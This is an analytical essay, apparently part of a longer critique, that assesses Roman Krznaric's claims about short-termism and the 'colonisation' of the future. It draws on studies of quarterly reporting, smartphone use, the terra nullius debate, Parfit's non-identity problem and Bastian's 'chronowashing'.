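The best-known evidence that financial markets shorten horizons comes from managers. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly in American companies, for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Eighty percent said that if their company looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target, they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. These answers don't show how often executives make such cuts or how much harm follows, but managers had little reason to invent a habit that reflects badly on them.

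As reporting rules changed between 1950 and 1970, American listed companies moved at different times from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam compared companies that had just begun to report more often with others that had not. Investment in fixed assets fell substantially after the change. Efficiency and sales growth later declined too, which suggests that managers had given up worthwhile projects and not merely cut waste.

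British evidence points the other way. The United Kingdom required quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shiva Rajgopal examined both changes in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (2017) and found no significant effect on investment or research spending. Fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015. The two results are compatible because the British rule was much milder. Companies could satisfy it with a descriptive statement and few figures, whereas a full set of quarterly accounts may put more pressure on managers. But if most companies keep reporting quarterly voluntarily, ending the requirement will not do much to make them plan further ahead.

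Krznaric favours ending quarterly reports, and the United States has moved partway towards this. In May 2026 the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, proposed letting public companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly. Companies would choose each year, and the public had until 6 July to comment, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Floats Twice-a-Year Reporting to Ease Company Burdens* (2026). Investor and adviser bodies, including the CFA Institute, warned that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs, as Almazora reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the rule, counted more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026).

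The United States has tried half-yearly reporting before. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warned that giving companies more options could leave the market less standardised. In mid-October the SEC was still finalising the rules on its agenda for the year, according to Ouseph (2026), in *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?*. Judging by the British figures, many companies might keep reporting quarterly, since the proposal would only make half-yearly reports optional.

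In *Missing the Target* (2022), the legal scholar Mark Roe argues that critics have misjudged the problem. If stock markets were depriving the American economy of long-term investment, he argues, research spending should have fallen as a share of national income, but it has risen. Investors have paid very high prices for technology companies whose largest profits lay years ahead. When large companies buy back shares, shareholders can invest the cash in younger firms. Individual managers may still cut research to meet a target, as Graham and his co-authors found, but other companies can make up for some of the loss.

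Roe's other argument, which bears more directly on Krznaric, is that a company may pollute even when it plans far ahead, because the harm falls on other people. It would do the same if its shareholders held their shares for fifty years. On this view, a carbon tax would do more for later generations than any change to reporting rules. Krznaric partly concedes the point when he objects to "long-term greedy" bankers, whose fault is not a short horizon. None of these studies tests the other half of his driver, speculative booms and busts.

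### Phones

Public attention seems to move on faster than it used to. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured how long topics stayed popular in *Accelerating Dynamics of Collective Attention* (2019). A hashtag among Twitter's 50 most popular stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They found similar acceleration in Google searches, cinema ticket sales and the phrases used in a century of books, but not in Wikipedia or scientific papers. They attribute the acceleration to people producing more and more material while total attention stays roughly the same, which makes each topic rise and fade sooner. Books and films sped up long before anyone owned a smartphone, so the findings support Krznaric's view that the problem has a deep history better than they support blaming phones in particular.

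For *Likes and Impulsivity* (2020), Tim Schulz van Endert and Peter Mohr collected phone usage records from 101 people and offered them choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Those who spent more time on their phones, particularly on social media and games, chose the immediate money more often. The study can't show whether phones make people impatient or impatient people spend more time on their phones.

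Noah Castelo and colleagues recruited 467 iPhone users for the trial reported in *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being* (2025). Participants installed an app that blocked mobile internet for two weeks but left calls and texts working, and were randomly assigned to start at once or two weeks later. Their ability to sustain attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing, and their mental health improved too. Only about a quarter kept the block in place for at least ten of the fourteen days, which suggests the habit is hard to break. The trial is strong evidence that constant internet access harms concentration, but it did not test whether people who concentrated better also cared more about the distant future.

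*Cohort Effects in Children's Delay of Gratification* (2018), by Stephanie Carlson and colleagues, compared marshmallow tests from the 1960s, 1980s and 2000s. The children of the 2000s waited about two minutes longer on average than those of the 1960s, although most adults in a separate survey expected them to give in sooner. Few of the children tested in the 2000s would have had touchscreens, so the result doesn't rule out phones as a cause of impatience. But it is evidence against the idea that decades of television, advertising and faster living had already made children less able to wait.

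The studies of phones measure attention and patience, but not concern for later generations. The tests of sustained attention last minutes, and the tests of patience ask participants to choose between sums of money for themselves, usually paid within months. A person could do badly on both and still vote for a sea wall that will protect strangers in 2090. Young adults are among the heaviest users of social media, yet Pew Research Center found in 2021 that younger Americans were more likely than older ones to have taken some action on climate change. Age groups differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether phones affect concern for the future. A better test would block mobile internet for a randomly chosen group and then ask all participants, as Jacobs and Matthews did, whether they would accept a cost now for a public benefit decades away.

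## Objections to the colonisation argument, and the replies

Krznaric's colonisation argument relies on a comparison with colonial Australia, and critics can dispute both the comparison and the conclusions he draws from it. The argument doesn't depend on his account of what causes short-termism, because people could wrong later generations through greed or indifference as easily as through impatience.

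### Did Britain apply terra nullius in Australia?

The historian Michael Connor argues in *Error Nullius Revisited* that the eighteenth century had no doctrine of terra nullius and that the colonists never used the phrase. It entered Australian politics only after 1977, when Paul Coe of the Redfern Legal Service borrowed it from an international court's opinion on Western Sahara. British officials also didn't think the continent was empty, since every governor from Arthur Phillip onwards carried instructions for dealing with its inhabitants. Connor accepts that the government and settlers took Aboriginal land, but thinks plain words such as "theft" describe this better than "terra nullius" does.

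The phrase gained its authority from the High Court of Australia's *Mabo vs Queensland No2* (1992). In that case, the Meriam people of the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait, challenged Queensland's claim that annexation in 1879 had made the Crown the owner of all their land. Queensland had acted as the owner in 1882, when it "reserved" the island of Mer for the Meriam and leased two acres of it to missionaries, according to the Australian Constitution Centre's *High Court Case Study* (2023).

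Justice Gerard Brennan explained how the law had come to support such claims. A state could acquire territory by conquering it, by receiving it from another ruler, or by occupying land that belonged to nobody. European governments enlarged the last category to include inhabited land whose people they considered "backward". English law also held that settlers in a "desert uninhabited" country brought English law with them, and courts applied this rule to New South Wales despite its inhabitants. The courts recognised no earlier owners, so they concluded that the Crown owned the land. In 1889 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, described New South Wales as having been "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law".

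Brennan called the basis of this theory "false in fact and unacceptable in our society", and six of the seven judges ruled for the Meriam. Parliament then passed the Native Title Act 1993, which, according to the government website Founding Docs, let Indigenous people across the country claim traditional rights to land the Crown had not granted to others. But the judges held that no Australian court could question British sovereignty. *No Decorous Veil*, a law article, calls it a paradox that the judges condemned the enlarged idea of terra nullius only in relation to property.

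Connor's main target was the historian Henry Reynolds, whose book *The Law of the Land* (1987) made the phrase famous. In *The Judges Judged* (2007), Reynolds replied that nobody had argued that officials used the term in 1788. Lawyers had applied it to Australia by 1965, well before historians did. He argued that the important fact was the government's decision, before the First Fleet sailed, that English law would be the colony's only law, with no place for Indigenous ownership. The lawyer David Ritter had argued in 1996 that the colonists needed no doctrine, because they took for granted that Aboriginal people had no rights in land. Reynolds found this hard to believe of a society so preoccupied with law.

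Andrew Fitzmaurice's *The Genealogy of Terra Nullius* (2007) traces the phrase "terra nullius" to international lawyers writing around the start of the twentieth century. The reasoning behind it came from a much older principle that a thing without an owner belongs to whoever takes it first. Critics of empire also used that principle, because it implied that Indigenous peoples already owned their land.

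Krznaric's wording meets part of the objection. In 2020 he wrote of "a legal doctrine today known as terra nullius", which doesn't imply that anyone called it that in 1788. He went on to say that the British treated the continent "as if there were no indigenous people there". This is wrong as an account of what officials believed, but fair as an account of property law. In a passage that Nettheim reproduces, Brennan wrote that the Crown could be called the owner only "on the hypothesis that there was nobody in occupation".

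Krznaric put it better when he told Henderson that the British took the land "despite the claims of indigenous people". That wording also fits the future better, because people often make decisions as if those alive in 2150 had no claim on them, even though hardly anyone believes the world will be empty then.

### Can the living colonise people who don't exist yet?

Indigenous Australians were there to resist the British, and two centuries later the Meriam won in court, but people born in 2150 can do nothing about decisions made today. Krznaric thinks this makes their position worse, pointing out in a TED talk transcribed on Amara that they cannot go on a Salt March, as Gandhi did, to defy their "colonial oppressors". This is a good answer on resistance, since nobody thinks infants' inability to object makes it acceptable to harm them. Redress is a bigger difference between the two cases.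 The High Court could recognise the Meriam's rights because their islands were still there, but no court in 2150 will be able to make the people of 2026 restore an ice sheet.

Parfit's non-identity problem casts doubt on whether later people have a complaint. Suppose a government must choose between coal and wind power. The two policies would create jobs in different towns, so different couples would meet, and even couples who would have met anyway would conceive children at different times. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. These changes spread until, by 2150, almost nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.

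If the government chooses coal, a woman called Amina will be born in 2150 in a town that floods every winter. Her life will be hard but worth living. Under the wind policy the town would stay dry, but Amina would never be born. The coal policy therefore does not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the same is true of her neighbours. If an act can wrong people only by making them worse off, the coal policy wrongs none of them.

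Parfit did not conclude that the policy was acceptable. He proposed that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle gives the government a reason to choose wind, but it gives Amina no grievance. That is awkward for Krznaric, because colonisers wrong particular people, and he assumes that future generations have a grievance too when he talks of a liberation struggle. He does not discuss the problem in his 2020 essay. The most useful replies come from philosophers who argue that the wrong lies in unchecked power.

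A girl born into slavery may exist only because the same man bought both her parents, but her owner still wrongs her. He has power over her that she can neither escape nor control, and he uses it for his own ends. In *Greenhouse Gas Emission and the Domination of Posterity* (2011), the philosopher John Nolt argues that people who emit greenhouse gases dominate later generations in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, because the slave owner and the girl are alive at the same time, while the emitters will be dead before those later generations are born. But the girl's case shows that owing one's existence to an unjust arrangement doesn't make the arrangement just.

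Nolt also answers the objection that later people will inherit vaccines, railways and scientific knowledge along with a warmer climate. He argues that no such benefits can cancel the injustice. Colonial governments built railways too, and few people now think this excused them. Someone who pays for a neighbour's new roof doesn't earn the right to tip rubbish into his garden. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who suffer the damage. For example, a family in Zurich may inherit most of the capital while Amina's town floods.

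The difficulty with the charge of domination is that no generation can avoid having power over later ones. The British could have chosen not to colonise, but the living cannot avoid affecting the people who come after them. Even a generation that left the climate as it found it would have had the power to change it. If unchecked power is wrong in itself, every generation is guilty, whatever it does. The charge is more convincing when it concerns particular uses of that power, such as easily avoidable emissions.

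The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a narrower account in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011). By the "tyranny of the contemporary" he means that each generation can take benefits for itself and leave the harms to its successors, who face the same temptation and start from a worse position. Krznaric's similar phrase, the "tyranny of the now", refers to the hold of short-term thinking over the living. Gardiner's account applies to coal, which brings benefits early and harm later, but not to a library, which also benefits later generations. It therefore explains how a generation can leave a great deal to its successors and still treat them unjustly.

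Gardiner has proposed a global constitutional convention to protect future generations. But its delegates would also be living people, and rules that were very hard to change would give them still more power over their successors. Van Marle (2022), a legal scholar at South Africa's University of the Free State, argues in *Reflections on The Good Ancestor* that a constitution should remain open to revision, and that treating it as unfinished "could hold space for future generations". That would leave later people free to change the rules, though it wouldn't protect them from damage already done to the climate.

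Together, these replies support Krznaric's claim that the living can treat later people unjustly, but they give less support to calling this "colonisation". "Domination" describes the same wrong without suggesting invaders, settlers or a people who were there first.

### Who are "we"?

Krznaric begins his 2020 essay with the claim that "Humankind has colonised the future", then adds that the attitude is found "particularly in high-income countries". The qualification matters because a family cooking over a wood fire in Malawi has done very little to change the climate of 2150.

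Michelle Bastian, who studies how societies use ideas about time, objects to this sort of "we". In *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, Bastian (2024) coined "chronowashing" on the model of greenwashing. It describes cases where a professed interest in changing how people think about time distracts from exploitation, including exploitation by those who call for the change. She criticises long-term thinking in general and mentions Krznaric only in a note.

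Bastian's main examples of the misleading "we" are the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, whom Krznaric greatly admires, and Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England. Both said that people fail to prevent environmental damage because it arrives too late for them to feel it. Bastian replies that many people have already felt it. In 1991 an American summit of environmental leaders of colour demanded protection from nuclear testing and toxic waste. Pollution caused nine million premature deaths in 2019, about one in six deaths worldwide. She argues that those with power could see such harm and did little because it fell on other people, disproportionately people of colour and Indigenous peoples. In her view, placing the damage in the future makes this inaction look like a failure of foresight, when racism explains much of it.

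This objection is persuasive about air pollution, but less so about nuclear waste or rising seas, where much of the harm lies in the future. It also weakens Krznaric's claim about the "tyranny of the now" more than his colonisation argument. If powerful people already see the harm and don't care, thinking further ahead will not make them care. The colonisation argument, by contrast, is already about some people using their power at the expense of others. Krznaric could accept most of what Bastian says about the present and add that the same people are also harming those who come later. To be consistent, though, he would have to stop referring to those responsible as "humankind".

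#### The 10,000-year clock

Bastian and Krznaric disagree most directly about the Clock of the Long Now. The inventor Danny Hillis conceived it to run for ten thousand years and mark years, centuries and millennia instead of hours. Its builders are putting the 61-metre mechanism inside a Texas mountain owned by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, who is paying for most of it. The initial budget was $42 million.

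Bastian considers the clock a clear case of chronowashing. She contrasts its message of patience with one-click ordering, insecure warehouse jobs and a British warehouse that destroyed millions of unsold items because sellers found storage too expensive. She calculates that an Amazon delivery driver on 2022 wages would have to work for 1,346 years to earn the clock's planned cost. She also observes that people describe the site as remote and empty without mentioning the history that may have left it so. Such descriptions echo the idea of terra nullius, which is unfortunate for a monument to long-term thinking.

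Krznaric is connected to the project because he is a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, as Earth4All notes. When Henderson suggested that Bezos's involvement made the clock a vanity project, Krznaric denied it but admitted "a tension" in taking money from the man he holds responsible for the "Buy Now" button. He conceded that the clock was less practical than the Svalbard seed vault, which protects millions of plant seeds, but defended it as a symbolic work like the medieval cathedrals that drew pilgrims.

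The comparison with a cathedral would be stronger if the public could visit the clock. After the project refused him a tour, a writer for The Drift drove to Texas during the pandemic and got no further than the gate of Bezos's ranch. More importantly, Krznaric offers no evidence that the clock makes anyone think further ahead. Bastian doesn't show that it distracts anyone from Amazon's labour practices either, and she herself uses it to draw attention to them. Her stronger point is that Amazon shapes the habits of far more people than the clock ever will. The Long Now Foundation could answer her better if it criticised its patron in public.

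Krznaric shares the worry about "longwashing", the use of long-term language to make ordinary self-interest look responsible, as his objection to "long-term greedy" bankers implies. He told Henderson that the aim should instead be to provide for everyone without using more than the planet can sustain. By that standard, Amazon deserves no credit for its patience with investments. The test is sensible, but it undercuts his defence of the clock, which is meant to make visitors think about ten thousand years but offers no guidance on what to do for anybody.

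#### Whose decolonisation?

van Marle has a different complaint about Krznaric's book. She thinks it reads too much like a self-help manual, with a toolkit for becoming a good ancestor, and that this works against the serious thinking he wants to encourage. She would have people accept "finitude, fragility and failure" and, following the novelist Jonathan Franzen, value small local efforts that may never add up to a solution. She says that her reservations concern his approach and style, and she does not object to his colonial language.

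Krznaric's call to "decolonise" the future is open to a criticism that Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang make in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), though they do not discuss him. They argue that decolonisation means returning land and power to Indigenous peoples, and that using the word for other good causes lets settlers feel they are on the right side without giving anything up. In the 2020 essay, Krznaric acknowledges that Indigenous Australians "still struggle against the legacy of terra nullius" and recommends the Māori idea of *whakapapa*, which links the living with their ancestors and descendants, but he says nothing there about returning land.

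A defender could reply that comparing two injustices need not belittle either, and that Krznaric at least treats the colonial one as unfinished. This reply justifies comparing how the living treat the future to how colonisers treated Australia, but not calling the remedy "decolonisation", since future people have no land for anyone to give back. Krznaric could drop that word without weakening his argument.

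### Do the living poor come first?

Krznaric himself asks whether the 150 million children at risk of dying from causes related to malnutrition should have a greater claim on attention and resources than people not yet born. He replies that the two struggles are not "mutually exclusive". He counts today's children among future generations, so spending on their health and schooling serves both causes. Restraining the fossil-fuel industry, he argues, does too.

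Often this is true. When a coal plant closes, it stops polluting its neighbours' air as well as warming the climate. Poverty can also keep people from thinking far ahead. Bastian contrasts the clock with the $2.7 billion that Bezos's former wife, MacKenzie Scott, gave away in June 2021. Much of it went to organisations that had often not known whether they would have money in two months. Scott hoped that secure funding would let them hire staff for the next five years.

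But part of the reply depends on counting living children as future generations. Unlike the unborn, they can suffer and be helped now. The objection is harder to answer when the two groups barely overlap. Suppose a poor country on a low-lying coast has $15 million to spend. It can treat 100,000 severely malnourished children, at $150 each, or strengthen a sea wall that will save 200,000 lives, all of them after 2100. Few of the children would live long enough to benefit from the wall.

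Krznaric's Scales argument supports the wall, because it counts all lives equally, no matter when people live. If he accepts that result, he has to tell the parents of starving children that strangers in the next century come first. If he rejects it, he needs a reason for giving the living priority, and saying that the two goals are "not mutually exclusive" doesn't provide one.

He could point out that doctors know how to treat malnutrition, whereas forecasts of floods and populations a century ahead may be wrong. The country may also be able to build the wall later, perhaps with taxes paid by children who survived, but no later government can save a child who dies this year. These reasons favour the children if the wall can wait until 2060, but they are much weaker if this is the last chance to build it.

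The Arrow leads to a different conclusion because it concerns harming people, not failing to help them. A rich country that floods Amina's town with its emissions can't excuse itself by pointing to its aid budget. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue distinguished the emissions poor people need to survive from those rich people could give up with little loss. Cutting luxury emissions protects later generations without taking food from anyone, and rich countries could also pay for both the treatment and the wall. Krznaric's reply is therefore largely right for rich countries. The poor country with $15 million still has to choose, and it should treat the children unless the wall can't wait.
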